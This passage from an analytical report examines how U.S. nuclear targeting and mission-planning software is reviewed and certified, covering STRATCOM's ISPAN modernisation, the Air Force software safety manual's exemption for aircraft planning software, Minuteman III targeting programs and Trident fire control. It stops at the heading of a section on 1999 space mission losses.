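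Government auditors have added little on these points. A GAO review of Pentagon information systems lists an ISPAN increment in its tables of programme costs. GAO did its 2012 study of nuclear targeting without access to the war plan, so it could not check the plan's accuracy.

STRATCOM has since turned to the nuclear part of the system. Welsh (2014), in *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, an Air Force news article, describes an extensive modernisation of that part, known as Increment 4. The U.S. Air Force's *Integrated Strategic Planning & Analysis Network* (2019), a budget document from February of that year, includes development money for Increment 5. This funding shows that the Air Force intended to keep developing ISPAN, but not how much of Increment 5 planners now use, how well it works, or how ISPAN relates to the AI additions that STRATCOM has discussed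 more recently.

### Less planning time and human review

None of the documents records how long anyone spent reviewing a target before or after the modernisation. They therefore do not show that reducing planning time to a third also reduced the time people have to check the plan to a third.

People spent much of the old 18-month planning process carrying output between computers, waiting for machine time and reconciling databases that held the same information in different forms. STRATCOM merged its 24 databases into one, which saved time without reducing scrutiny. The merger may even improve scrutiny, since a reviewer who sees one current record is less likely to approve an outdated one.

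The stable nucleus has a more mixed effect on review. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan contains 3,000 pairings of weapon and target. If planners rebuild all of them in 18 months, reviewers must check about 167 a month. If 2,400 carry over and planners rework the other 600 in six months, reviewers must check only 100 a month. They could give each new pairing more attention but might not look at the 2,400 old ones at all. Miller's team found its tank factories and mines among pairings that had already passed through the system.

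When sizing its computers in 1994, USSTRATCOM assumed 30 planners in targeting, 50 in weapons assignment, 50 in analysis and 9 in quality review. Analysts also check plans, so the nine reviewers were not the only people who could notice an error. Modernisation was expected to cut personnel by 26 per cent, according to FAS. Duncan warned that the transition was highly risky, because planners would have to maintain one SIOP on the old system while building another on the new, and that STRATCOM could not get the lost posts back if problems arose. The sources do not record how many of the cuts fell on people who reviewed plans.

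The pressure on review is easier to infer for adaptive planning, because a team with a day to produce an option cannot put it through months of analysis and a war game. The 24 hours do not include approval, so in principle senior officials can take as long as they wish. In a crisis they may want to decide quickly, particularly if the target is mobile and the option loses its value when the target moves.

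Testing before the crisis can make up for some of this. If a program has converted thousands of aim points correctly, a planner has reason to trust it with one more, but less reason to trust it with something new. According to the 1994 requirements, planners in a fast-changing situation would have to use the tools in ways their designers might not have foreseen. The requirements also include rules that users can change. A planner could then adapt the software within hours, but a mistake in a rule could affect every assignment that depends on it, and the people checking the option would have to check the rule as well as the result.

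## The Air Force software rules and the exemption for aircraft planning

Software inside a nuclear weapon system faces much stricter examination than STRATCOM's missile-planning software did in the 1997 tests. The Air Force sets the rules in its software safety manual, DAFMAN 91-119, issued in March 2020 and amended in August 2022. Under these rules, outside experts examine source code and, for the most sensitive programs, look for sabotage. A one-sentence note exempts the software that plans aircraft missions and gives a reason for treating a planning tool more leniently than the weapon.

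A newer edition may be coming. Segura's Air Force news article, *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, describes a three-day meeting at which more than 80 specialists worked on a rewrite. According to a U.S. Air Force photograph caption, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the work took place at Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, in June 2025, and publication was expected later that year. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the 2020 edition with the 2022 changes. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who heads the division in charge, said his team wanted to help programs comply "without slowing you down". It is unclear whether the new edition will keep the exemption.

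### What the manual covers

The rules apply to nuclear weapon system software that handles data for any of eight purposes, from targeting a weapon to making it safe. Data files, scripts and configuration files count as software if they affect how the weapon system operates, so a file of target coordinates seems to count. The rules also cover software that serves none of the eight purposes but exchanges data with software that does.

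A chapter on critical signals considerably narrows the scope of the rules. Without that limit, they would cover much of nuclear planning. For example, a program that turns an aim point into a file for a bomber processes data to target a weapon.

Critical signals help to activate a critical function (one that readies a nuclear weapon for use) or to make the weapon safe. The Department of the Air Force lists seven:

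- **Authorize:** someone enters the code that unlocks the weapon.
- **Prearm:** the operator gives a first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission.
- **Launch:** the rocket motors of a ground-launched missile ignite.
- **Release:** the weapon separates from its aircraft.
- **Arm:** the weapon becomes ready to fire when it receives a fuzing signal.
- **Navigation validation:** the system validates the target's location before it enables the fuze, and protects the targeting data.
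- **Safing command:** the operator or the system puts the weapon into a safe state.

A critical signal starts with human intent, which the manual defines as the action of an authorised person to engage a critical function. When a bomber's crew gives prearm consent, for example, the human intent is the movement of the switch. One computer reads the switch, another formats a message, and a data line carries the message to the weapon. The program office, which manages the system, must trace this path and list every component on it, how each could affect the signal, and what protects the signal from that effect.

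A component on the signal's path affects safety only if it can interpret the signal, or can alter it so that a critical function activates wrongly or the weapon cannot return to a safe state. The Air Force treats a converter that only changes the digital form of an encrypted message as having no safety impact, because it can do neither.

The Air Force treats it as a reliability problem if the software fails to pass on the crew's order to prearm a weapon, but as a safety problem if it fails to pass on the withdrawal of that order. The rules therefore give safing commands priority over all other messages and require that a single human action be enough to cancel a signal.

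This works well for preventing accidental explosions, but it is harder to apply to a coordinate, which has no equivalent of a switch's safe position. A latitude of 52.31 degrees is no safer in itself than one of 52.37. The Air Force partly addresses this by requiring the software to invalidate the navigation information and prevent arming if a software failure has compromised the stored location of the target or the weapon. This protects against corruption that the software detects, but not against a wrong coordinate that was received and stored intact.

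### Who reviews the software

The Air Force Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch decides how much review a program needs. The strictest review is the Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), and the Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) is less demanding. For some updates, the branch requires only regression testing, which repeats selected tests on software that has changed.

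| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs it | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | The developer, or a body the program office chooses |
| What it examines | Whether the software does what it should and nothing else, including sabotage | Whether the software meets the safety requirements | Whether an update has disturbed critical signals or safing commands |
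| Test procedures | The reviewers write their own | The reviewers may use the developer's | The developer's |
| Main triggers | Software that initiates, can alter or validates a critical signal, or shares memory with software that can alter one | Software that carries targeting data inside the delivery platform, supplies navigation data, passes on critical signals or tests certain components | An update to software that does not normally affect critical signals but might do so through an unforeseen interaction |

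The Department of the Air Force requires NSCCA and NSATE reviewers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. The reviewers may not belong to the developer's company. Within the government, reviewers and developers may not share a manager below the commander of a major command or the director of an agency. A developer may not hire a former reviewer for the same program for three years, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer. Reviewers sign nondisclosure agreements and may not share their methods with the developer. Their error reports should not reveal which test found the fault. At the end, the reviewers should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result bit for bit with the delivered copy.

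The program office selects the reviewing organisation, but the Safety Center must approve the choice. This is a reasonable safeguard against an office picking a friendly reviewer, though it would be stronger if the Safety Center chose the reviewer itself.

In an NSATE, the reviewers assume that any faults are accidental. In an NSCCA, they also search for deliberate faults, protect their own work against sabotage and report suspicious findings directly to the Safety Center. Unlike these reviews, regression testing is not independent, since developers may run their own tests. The Safety Center permits regression testing only where it has judged an effect on nuclear functions to be unlikely.

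When a file of target coordinates is loaded into a bomber, software that only carries the coordinates to the weapon would need an NSATE, and software that validates the target's location would need an NSCCA, the strictest review. The planning program that wrote the file could have set the coordinates to any value. The Air Force wants targeting data protected as a critical signal, and software that initiates or can alter such a signal needs an NSCCA. Without the exemption, there would be a good case for requiring an NSCCA for the planning program too.

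### The argument for the exemption

The exemption is in paragraph 3.1.5.6, on navigation validation. After requiring protection for targeting data, the Department of the Air Force adds that aircraft mission planning software needs no Nuclear Safety Design Certification (the Safety Center's approval of a design), because the operator "establishes human intent by entering targeting data into the nuclear weapon system". With the steps that come from elsewhere in the manual filled in, the argument runs as follows:

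1. Certification protects critical signals against unauthorised creation, alteration or loss.
2. A critical signal begins with human intent, the action of an authorised person.
3. For aircraft, that action is the operator's entry of the targeting data.
4. Mission planning software has finished its work before the operator enters the data.
5. So there is no critical signal for certification to protect while the planning software runs.

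Most of the rules are consistent with the account of what certification protects. They cover the signal's path from the crew's action to the weapon, but little of what comes before it. The Department of the Air Force's (2023) companion manual on weapon system design likewise limits safety design certification to designs and modifications that affect nuclear surety. As noted earlier, a wrong target need not violate any of the four surety standards.

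The parent instruction for both manuals, the Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), complicates the exemption. Its purpose is to prevent the unauthorised activation of critical functions, and its examples include unapproved or inadvertent targeting. A crew that unknowingly loads the coordinates of a town has surely targeted the town inadvertently. A defender of the exemption could reply that targeting is inadvertent only if nobody meant to enter any target. The wording allows that reading, but an entry would then count as deliberate even if the crew had no idea what it contained.

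Treating the operator's entry as human intent is harder to justify. The manual defines human intent as an action, but people can perform an action without intending everything that follows from it. Someone who signs a contract without reading it has agreed to it, and a court may well enforce it, but the signature is poor evidence that they wanted a particular clause. An operator who enters coordinates intends to attack a place and uses the numbers only to identify it. The argument therefore also requires that the operator know which place the data describe, or at least be able to notice if they described another, and the note omits this premise.

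Errors in planning software can reach the weapon even though the software finishes its work before the operator's entry. The operator may only be passing on targeting data that already exist. If the data are wrong, the operator starts the signal with authorisation, but nobody chose its content. Prearm consent is different because the crew creates that signal by operating a switch, and a planning program that ran the day before does not affect what "prearm" means.

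### Typed coordinates, loaded files and cruise missile routes

The missing premise is most plausible when a crew types in the coordinates. The Department of the Air Force seems to have considered something like this. On aircraft with several crew members, its rules allow only one at a time to enter targeting data, and they require the system to identify improper entries and warn the operator.

If the target is a bunker at 52.31 degrees north and a crew member types 52.37, the system may well accept the number, because it is a valid latitude. But the crew has studied the target and has only a few familiar numbers to check. They can read the coordinates back, plot them on a map and see that they fall on a town. The exemption is reasonable here, provided that the crew makes the check. If the planning software printed 52.37 on the mission sheet, careful typing would not correct the error, but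 plotting the coordinates might still reveal it.

Suppose the planning software writes the coordinates to a file and the crew loads it. The crew intends to load the target assigned to the mission, but if the file contains a different one, loading it looks exactly the same. The crew could display the coordinates and compare them with the mission sheet, which is a good way to find copying errors. But if the planning program also produced the sheet, the comparison can't reveal an error in the program. To find one, the crew would need the coordinates from another source, such as the target record from before the program converted it. The exemption does not depend on any such check.

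Other rules protect the file on its way to the aircraft. Developers who put critical data on portable media must use error-detecting methods, and they must compare a write-once disc with the original using software other than the software that wrote the disc. The manual's glossary doesn't define critical data, but mission files would seem to qualify. If so, these rules help ensure that the file in the aircraft matches the one that left the planning room, but they don't catch errors made before then.

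The Air Force is warier of uncertified software in the rules that the 2022 change added for continuous delivery, the practice of releasing frequent small updates without certifying each one. The Department of the Air Force permits this for less critical software only if nuclear critical software, which can affect critical signals, accepts no data from it. The critical software may still send status data out. A mission file goes in the opposite direction, from a planning program without safety certification towards software that the Air Force reviews closely. This breaks no rule, because the continuous delivery provisions don't cover mission planning, but it makes the operator the only barrier at a point where the Air Force would otherwise want a technical one.

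Even a diligent crew can do little to catch wrong data in a cruise missile. After release, the missile flies by itself, perhaps for more than a thousand kilometres, so it needs a route as well as a target. Suppose the route has 200 points, each with a latitude, longitude, height and speed. At five seconds a value, checking all 800 values against a printed list would take about 67 minutes. For a bomber carrying twelve such missiles, it would take more than 13 hours.

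Experiments on human checking could show how many errors a crew would miss in that time. But even a crew that missed none would know only that the file matches the list. To judge the route itself, the crew would have to know whether the height at point 140 clears the ridge beneath it and whether the missile can make the turn at point 141. Software calculated these values because people could not easily do so, and the crew could not easily recalculate them.

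The exemption is partly defensible here, because the crew could check the target, which is still one pair of coordinates. Many route errors would also be safe by the Air Force's definition, because the missile would crash or navigation validation would keep the warhead from arming. An error in the stored target is more dangerous, because a system that checks the missile's position against that target would presumably not detect it. The operator's intent therefore cannot sensibly cover the route, and it could cover the destination only if someone compares the destination with an independent record.

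The manual doesn't mention software for planning cruise missile routes, so it is also unclear whether the exemption covers it. The Air Force could call this aircraft mission planning, since a bomber carries the missile and the bomber's crew may load the data. But the missile flies without a crew on values that a program has calculated, much like a ballistic missile, and the Air Force certifies some of the programs that prepare targeting data for its Minuteman III missiles. If the exemption exists because a person understands what he or she is entering, it shouldn't cover cruise missile routes.

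Treating aircraft planning leniently has better justifications than the one in the note. Plans for aircraft change with the weather, enemy defences and the availability of tankers. If every software update needed an outside review, crews might have to keep using an old version with known faults. An exempt program may also face other checks. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) divides design certification into four parts: safety design, compatibility, weapon system safety rules and technical orders. Exemption from one part doesn't by itself remove the others, though a given item may not need all four.

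These reasons, which concern cost and alternative checks, would support a narrower exemption. The Air Force could exempt planning software where an operator can realistically verify the data, and require more where nobody can. It already makes a similar concession for navigation. A navigation source may not need an NSATE if the weapon system combines it with an independent source that works on a different physical principle, for example, if it combines an inertial system with radar. The software that combines the two would then most likely need an NSCCA. The manual also bars general-purpose computers from components that affect critical signals. Where critical data must pass through a general-purpose computer, a separately configured computer can validate the data.

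For mission planning, this would mean leaving the large, frequently changing planning program uncertified and having a smaller, independent program check its output. The Air Force could then concentrate its strictest review on the checker.

The rules do not clearly require anyone to estimate how often a wrong target would get through. The Department of the Air Force's surety instruction requires a probabilistic risk assessment where a system fails to meet a safety design requirement and relies on alternative measures instead. A planning program that needs no certification has not failed to meet such a requirement, so the exemption does not seem to trigger an assessment.

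### Readable code and machine learning

Programs that undergo NSCCA or NSATE must also meet coding rules. Reviewers evaluate the source code, the text that a compiler turns into machine instructions. They may also use models and design documents, but may not base their judgement on these alone. The Department of the Air Force wants all source code to be understandable and easy to audit, even if another program generated it. Coding standards must require deterministic execution, which means that a program given the same input in the same state behaves the same way. Developers should write new software in Ada, C or C++, and a program may not modify its own instructions. A stricter rule applies only to software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands. It bans methods that make the order of execution unpredictable, including any algorithm that uses "random execution".

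The manual does not mention machine learning, so any account of how it affects such systems is an inference. A trained neural network typically consists of a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, and a file of numbers called weights, which are set by training on examples. A large network can have billions of weights.

A neural network is deterministic if its weights and the order of its arithmetic are fixed and the program makes no random choices. A programmer can also write the arithmetic in C. The weights are the main obstacle. If the Air Force regards them as automatically generated code, the demand for intelligibility looks impossible to meet at present, because nobody can read a billion numbers and explain why the network chose one aim point over another.

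If the weights count as a data file instead, the network might satisfy the letter of that rule. NSCCA reviewers would still have to verify that it performs its authorised functions "and nothing else", and their usual methods would help only a little. For instance, the Air Force prefers to find unused code with tests that show whether every statement has run. A simple network runs the same statements for every input, so a single test can cover nearly all of them and reveal almost nothing about how the network would handle other targets.

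A neural network would therefore have great difficulty passing an NSCCA, and probably an NSATE, under the current rules. C code that a programmer writes with help from a language model would not have the same difficulty, because reviewers can read and judge it like any other code.

Aircraft mission planning software needs no safety design certification, so it is also exempt from the rules on readable code and deterministic execution. This manual would not stop developers from putting a neural network into the planning program, and the network's output could reach the weapon once an operator had loaded the file. Other rules might prevent this, but the reasoning behind the exemption would still apply, because the operator would be "entering targeting data" however the program had produced them.

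### Whether the rules reach STRATCOM

STRATCOM's own planning software is used earlier in the process. Read broadly, the manual covers some of it, because that software processes data to target nuclear weapons. The Air Force also funds and manages the development of ISPAN, STRATCOM's planning network. If the rules already excluded all planning software, the Air Force probably wouldn't have needed to exempt aircraft planning software, although the exemption note may only be a clarification.

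The evidence that the manual does not cover targeting software is stronger. The manual applies to organisations that design, develop, evaluate, operate or acquire Air Force nuclear weapon systems, and it covers only the software of those systems. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and a means of delivering it, with associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel. "Support equipment" more naturally means things like test sets and loading gear, though it could include a planning computer in Omaha. The Department of the Air Force's certification instruction similarly requires certification for software that handles, maintains or operates nuclear weapons or weapon systems. Software that assigns targets does none of these things in the ordinary sense.

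STRATCOM is also a joint command, not part of the Air Force. The Department of the Air Force's policy directive on nuclear surety gives the department's Chief of Safety oversight of the weapons and weapon systems in its own custody. Those systems presumably don't include STRATCOM's planning network.

The Pentagon-wide surety instruction binds commands such as STRATCOM, but the Department of Defense divides the work. The military departments set design criteria and certify hardware and software, while the commanders must ensure the safety, security and control of the weapon systems for which they are responsible. STRATCOM does not issue the certifications, and the Air Force issues them for weapon systems that it manages, so neither may be responsible for certifying a planning program that belongs to STRATCOM and is not part of a weapon system.

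The manual therefore probably doesn't cover most of STRATCOM's planning software, particularly the databases and damage calculations whose results go to human planners. It is less clear whether the manual covers programs whose output a weapon uses unchanged. The Safety Center's nuclear weapons safety branch determines whether the manual's requirements apply, and the Air Force records the items it has certified in its Master Nuclear Certification List. That list is better evidence of how the Air Force treats a particular program than the manual's general wording. The exemption mentions only aircraft, so it doesn't apply to programs that prepare missile data.

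## Minuteman III: which targeting programs are certified

The Air Force has published a list of the main programs that prepare targeting data for Minuteman III, the missile that the United States keeps on alert in underground silos. The list is in *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures*, an instruction dated 22 April 2026 from Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles. The instruction applies the Air Force software manual to Minuteman. Software that "commands, controls, targets, or retargets" the missiles, along with "associated support software", needs nuclear certification, the formal finding that it meets the rules for use with nuclear weapons.

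In practice, the Air Force certifies only some of the programs that contribute a number to a Minuteman target, though a literal reading would include them all. In two cases on the list, it does not certify the program that produces the data but does certify the next program to handle it.

### How a target becomes a set of constants

Minuteman's flight program, the software that steers the missile, uses target constants. These values are correct only for the launcher and target they were computed for. The guidance computer holds four sets of target data, each for a different mission.

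A much simpler machine, which throws a ball at a fixed angle of 45 degrees over flat ground with no air, needs only one such constant, the ball's release speed v. The ball lands at a distance of v²/g, where g is the strength of gravity. For a target 1,000 metres away, with g at 9.81 metres per second squared, v is 99.0 metres per second. It is 102.0 if either the target or the machine is moved to make the distance 1,060 metres. Somebody who sees the number 102.0 can't tell where the ball will land without knowing where the machine is. The right v also depends on having the right value for g. If g is really 9.80, a ball thrown for 1,000 metres lands a metre too far.

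The Minuteman Operational Targeting Program simulates the missile's flight to find the constants. It runs on a computer in the launch control centre, the missile crew's underground post. Air Force Global Strike Command doesn't publish the method, but a common way to solve such a problem is to compute a trial flight, measure how far it misses, adjust the constants and repeat until the miss is small enough.

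The program starts from a target case, which identifies the missile and contains the target data, other trajectory details and the warhead's fuzing values. The 625th Strategic Operations Squadron, a unit under the command, produces these cases, and an operator can also type one in. A shortened form of the case calls up stored values and default settings, which reduces typing and the chance of typing errors, but a wrong default could affect every case that uses it.

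The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which does mapping and surveying for the military, supplies the precise position of each launcher and a model of gravity in the launch region. The launcher's position matters about as much as the target's because the missile navigates from its starting point. An error of one kilometre there can shift the impact by up to roughly a kilometre. The program needs a gravity model because the missile's accelerometers cannot sense gravity and read zero in free fall.

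Winds and air density at high altitude affect the warhead's path and its fuzing. The Combat Climatology Center supplies annual averages of both for many points over the target area. The weather on the day will differ from the average, so some error remains even if every program copies the figures perfectly. The Air Force presumably counts this error as part of the missile's ordinary inaccuracy.

The last main input is a database that contains the masses of all missile and payload configurations and a reference model of the Earth's shape. The command doesn't name the database's supplier.

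### The list of programs

The 625th Squadron also produces the databases used in these calculations. One holds launch site data, including each launcher's position and local gravity. Another holds the execution plan, which covers the attack options and their timing. The table lists the main programs. Certification is marked "implied" where it follows from the general rule but Air Force Global Strike Command doesn't state it for that program. The last column shows whether the command lists the program as a critical component for targeting.

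| Program | Purpose | Nuclear certification | Critical component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman Operational Targeting Program | Simulates the flight and computes target constants | Implied | Yes |
| MERGER | Builds the launch site database | No | No |
| QUICK (Quality Inspection Checker Program) | Verifies the launch site database | Yes | Yes |
| Mission Planning Program | Produces the data set for the execution plan database | No | No |
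| Execution Plan Program Database Generator | Builds the execution plan database from that data set and verifies its data | Yes | Yes |
| Execution Plan Program | Computes execution plan values for each missile | Implied | Yes |
| Operational Flight Program | Uses the target constants in flight | Implied | Yes |
| Strategic Targeting Support Software | Simulates the launch centre's computer, for analysis and test launches | Not stated | Not listed |

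The command accepts either a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), the strictest review, or "Independent Validation and Verification" for evaluating nuclear critical software, so a certified program has not necessarily been through an NSCCA. The command doesn't state which of the two QUICK received.

The office that manages the missile system must test and release uncertified programs too, and the command must approve them for use. The process is nearly the same as for certified programs, apart from the NSCCA and the certification itself. The main practical difference is how the command treats known faults. It can field an uncertified program with a minor fault if the program office agrees. A certified program with a known fault also needs the consent of two safety offices, and the fault must not affect nuclear safety.

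MERGER and the Mission Planning Program also remain under two-person control, although neither is a critical component. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to them, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step. The command requires this "to ensure system integrity" and exempts only certain test versions.

Two-person control protects well against one person changing a program or substituting another version, but much less against an accidental programming error. If MERGER writes a wrong latitude into a database of launch sites, two people can watch it run and follow every step of the procedure without seeing anything unusual.

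### Why certify only the checker

The launch site database is the best example of the pattern. MERGER, which is not certified, produces the database, and QUICK, which is certified, verifies it. Air Force Global Strike Command doesn't say why only QUICK is certified. A plausible reason is that if QUICK catches every harmful error, faults in MERGER cause delay and extra work but don't endanger anyone. The Air Force could then change MERGER without paying for another independent review each time.

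The saving is greatest when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The check is the same whether the answer came from a careful mathematician or a lucky guess.

Checking a database of launch sites requires something outside the database to compare it with, because nothing about the latitude 47.52 shows that it belongs to a particular silo. The value of QUICK's certification therefore depends a good deal on what QUICK uses for comparison, which the command doesn't describe.

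The certified Database Generator builds the execution plan database from a data set produced by the Mission Planning Program, which is not certified. According to the 2026 instruction, the Database Generator also verifies the data. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2019), the edition it replaced, mentions only that the program builds the database.

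If the Database Generator rejects bad input from the Mission Planning Program, it works much as QUICK does. But if it also introduces errors while building the database, it has to check its own work, and the main protection against those errors is the independent review that led to its certification. So the Air Force doesn't consistently separate the program that produces data from the program that checks them. It more consistently requires data from an uncertified program to pass through a certified one before use.

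The Minuteman Operational Targeting Program has no separate certified checker on the list. The Air Force relies on the quality of the program itself, which the general rule requires it to certify. This may be because the program runs in the launch control centre and may have to compute constants for a new target at short notice, whereas the squadron can build and check a launch site database well in advance. A second program could take the finished constants, simulate a flight and compare the impact point with the target, but it would need a good model of its own and time to run.

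The squadron's Strategic Targeting Support Software simulates how the launch centre's computer runs the targeting program, so it is useful for finding out what the program will do. But a faithful simulation would reproduce the program's mistakes, so agreement between the two would be poor evidence that the constants are right.

The arrangement may also change. General Stephen Davis, the head of Global Strike Command, describes a planned Strategic Mission Planning and Execution System in his statement to the Senate, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (2026). The system would combine older mission planning systems into one tool, but it is unclear whether these include MERGER and the Mission Planning Program. If they do, the Air Force will have to decide whether to certify the whole tool or keep a separate checker outside it.

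### What a successful check establishes

A launch site database that passes QUICK has met whatever tests QUICK contains, and because QUICK is certified, there is reason to think it runs those tests correctly. How much a pass shows about the launch sites depends on the tests.

If MERGER swapped two digits and changed a silo's latitude from 47.52 to 47.25, the recorded position would be 30 kilometres from the silo. A test of whether the recorded position lies inside the missile field might miss this error, because the fields are large. A comparison with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's list of launcher positions would catch it.

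If the agency's list itself contained the wrong value, 47.25, the comparison would not detect the error. Comparing the launch site database with the targeting program's own database wouldn't detect it either, because both take their launcher positions from that list, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. Finding the error would require another survey or a record that doesn't derive from the list.

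Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose MERGER makes a serious error in one database in 100, and QUICK misses one such error in 100. If the misses are independent of the errors, a serious MERGER error gets through in one database in 10,000. Suppose also that one database in 1,000 contains a serious error from the source. QUICK can't detect these, so the total is about 11 in 10,000, ten of which come from the source. A checker ten times better would reduce the total only to 10.1 in 10,000, so once the checker is good, further effort is better spent on the source.

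The misses may also not be independent. The Department of the Air Force's independence rules separate QUICK's reviewers from its authors, but they don't require MERGER and QUICK to have different authors. If one team wrote both and misread the format of the source data, QUICK could repeat MERGER's mistake and approve the result. A good reviewer would look for this, but would have to study the source format as well as QUICK's code.

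The 625th Squadron produces Minuteman targeting material and is also the "verification agency" for all targeting of land-based missiles. For test launches, the squadron appoints one officer to generate and verify the material and a second to monitor production and check its quality, and the two review the finished package together. The command doesn't set out the same division for material that goes to the operational silos, although the squadron's internal procedures may well do so.

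The Air Force regularly fires Minuteman missiles from Vandenberg in California and can measure where they land. The command requires these tests to use the operational software, so an accurate flight is good evidence that the targeting program and the flight program work. It is much weaker evidence that the launch data for a silo in Montana are correct, because the test missile starts from a different launcher and flies to a different target. A wrong latitude for one operational silo could therefore go undetected no matter how many tests succeed.

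Even this evidence may become harder to obtain. Minuteman III has been on alert for 55 years. Davis expects test components to become scarce and the test launchers to need substantial repairs before Sentinel replaces the missile.

### The planned target

According to Air Force Global Strike Command, an NSCCA must ensure that a program doesn't contribute to any of five outcomes. Four concern problems such as inadvertent launch, unsafe operation and the mishandling of codes, and the fifth is "delivery of a nuclear weapon outside the specified boundary of the planned target". The command doesn't publish the size of that boundary.

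This goes further than the four surety standards, which on an ordinary reading do not cover where a warhead lands. If a fault in the targeting program sent a missile launched on proper orders to the wrong town, the command would count it as a nuclear safety violation. The Air Force therefore already accepts that software that only supplies numbers can cause such a violation. This weakens the argument that planning tools need less scrutiny because they cannot launch anything.

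But the rule does not cover the choice of target. In the earlier bunker example, an NSCCA should be able to find a fault that makes the targeting program compute constants for 52.37 degrees north instead of 52.31. It would not reveal that refugees now live in the bunker, and it would be unreasonable to expect it to.

Another case falls between these two. The planners choose 52.31, but an earlier program changes it to 52.37 before anyone writes the target case. A reviewer of the targeting program would then presumably treat 52.37 as the planned target, because that is what the program receives. The program accurately delivers the warhead to a place that no planner chose. This error departs from the plan, but the NSCCA of the targeting program does not cover it, because it happened before that program received the target.

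Much therefore depends on how the Air Force checks the target cases. The 625th Squadron must "produce and validate" them, along with three databases: launch sites, the execution plan, and the survey and weather data for the targeting program. The command names a certified program that verifies the data in the first two databases, but none for the target cases or the survey and weather data. The squadron may use software that the instruction leaves out, or people may compare the cases with STRATCOM's records. Still, the target case most directly determines where the warhead goes, and the public account gives less information about how it is verified than about how the launch site database is verified.

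The command also lists the discs that carry target cases as non-critical components under two-person control. This seems to conflict with the Air Force software manual, which requires targeting data to be protected as a critical signal. The two are consistent if two-person control is part of that protection. It would help prevent anyone from altering a case after the squadron has validated it, but would not help ensure that the validated case was right.

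A wrong target is also harder to notice than a wrong program. A unit can discover that it has loaded incorrect software into a launch site by comparing version numbers with an official list, but this check would not reveal a wrong coordinate in the data of a correct version. When a unit has loaded incorrect software, the command requires it to load the correct version as soon as possible, report the incident, and consider taking the missile off alert until an investigation is complete.

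### Trident submarine missiles

The computation is harder for the Navy because a submarine moves. Robert Gates recounts in *Early Dahlgren Roles in the Submarine Launched Ballistic Missile System Development* that in 1958 the Navy asked its laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, to study how a submarine could compute aiming data on board. Ideally the crew would do this just before launch, using the submarine's current position, but computers were then too large to install on a submarine and too unreliable to depend on at launch.

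Dahlgren did most of the work ashore instead. Its staff simulated many trajectories on one of the most powerful computers of the time and used the results to derive formulas for the guidance data for any combination of launch point and target. They then used the formulas to prepare cards for the submarine. The USS *George Washington* carried some 300,000 of these cards when it left on the first nuclear patrol in November 1960. In principle, people ashore could have checked every card before the submarine sailed.

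For Poseidon, a later missile with several warheads for separate targets, Dahlgren divided the computation between the submarine and the missile. The missile used a simplified model of gravity in flight. The submarine's fire control computer calculated an offset to the target point to compensate for this simplification and for the effect of the atmosphere on re-entry. According to Gates, Trident still follows this principle.

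The missile may therefore deliberately steer towards a point other than the target, so the two sets of coordinates can differ even when everything is working properly. Checking that the offset is right requires modelling gravity and re-entry, which is a much larger task than comparing two lists. A submarine's launch position also isn't fixed, so a crew can't rely on a database of launch sites that a program like QUICK has already verified. For both reasons, the quality of the fire control software probably matters more for Trident.

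Dahlgren still develops this software. A U.S. Navy account from 2016 says it designs, tests and maintains the weapons control and mission planning software for submarine missiles, and analyses targeting data at system level. One team was responsible for the quality of all such products before they went to the American and British submarine fleets and to STRATCOM. Dean, a former Dahlgren manager, writes in his memoir *My Years in the SLBM Program* that in the 1980s the laboratory put software development and quality assurance in one division and the analysis of trajectories and accuracy in another. He also helped develop a device that recorded the Trident computer's performance every 125 milliseconds, so that programmers and quality staff could see how the software interacted with the hardware.

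Keeping developers and checkers close together helps because people who know a program well often find its faults fastest, but they are also more likely to share its developers' assumptions.

Dean gives an example of a different limit, which would apply to independent checkers too. At the first submarine launch of Trident II, in March 1989, the missile spun out of control and had to be destroyed. Gates, who led the missile assessment group, suspected that the nozzles had jammed. His group added jammed nozzles to its simulation and reproduced the failure. The cause was a plume of water that rose higher than expected and got into a nozzle. The simulation could explain the failure afterwards, but only once somebody had thought to include jammed nozzles.

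Outside Dahlgren, responsibility lies with Strategic Systems Programs, the Navy command that manages Trident. Wolfe (2026), in *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, describes the command's support for the weapon as "cradle-to-grave". Strategic Systems Programs says it is also responsible for the safety and security of all nuclear weapon systems in the Navy's custody. The same command therefore runs the program and answers for its safety, whereas the Air Force has its Safety Center certify the design.

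The Navy's reviews include people from outside the service. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires every military department to certify software that affects nuclear surety and to keep a list of what it has certified. Each department must also conduct safety studies of its weapon systems through a surety group. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency provides a member for these studies, and commands such as STRATCOM provide members when required. Each year the department must report to the Pentagon on the group's unresolved findings.

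These rules apply to the Navy as well as the Air Force, but each department sets its own certification standards and decides which software affects surety. None of these accounts gives the certification status of individual Dahlgren programs, so they don't show whether the Navy also leaves some generators uncertified and relies on a certified checker.

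## Two space missions lost in 1999 to wrong data

The public accounts of Minuteman and Trident describe no case in which wrong data got past the checks. Investigators have written more openly about space missions, which depend on data in much the same way. People on the ground prepare values, and software in the vehicle uses them as given. In 1999 the Air Force lost a communications satellite and NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because of wrong values.

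### One constant on the Centaur's flight tape

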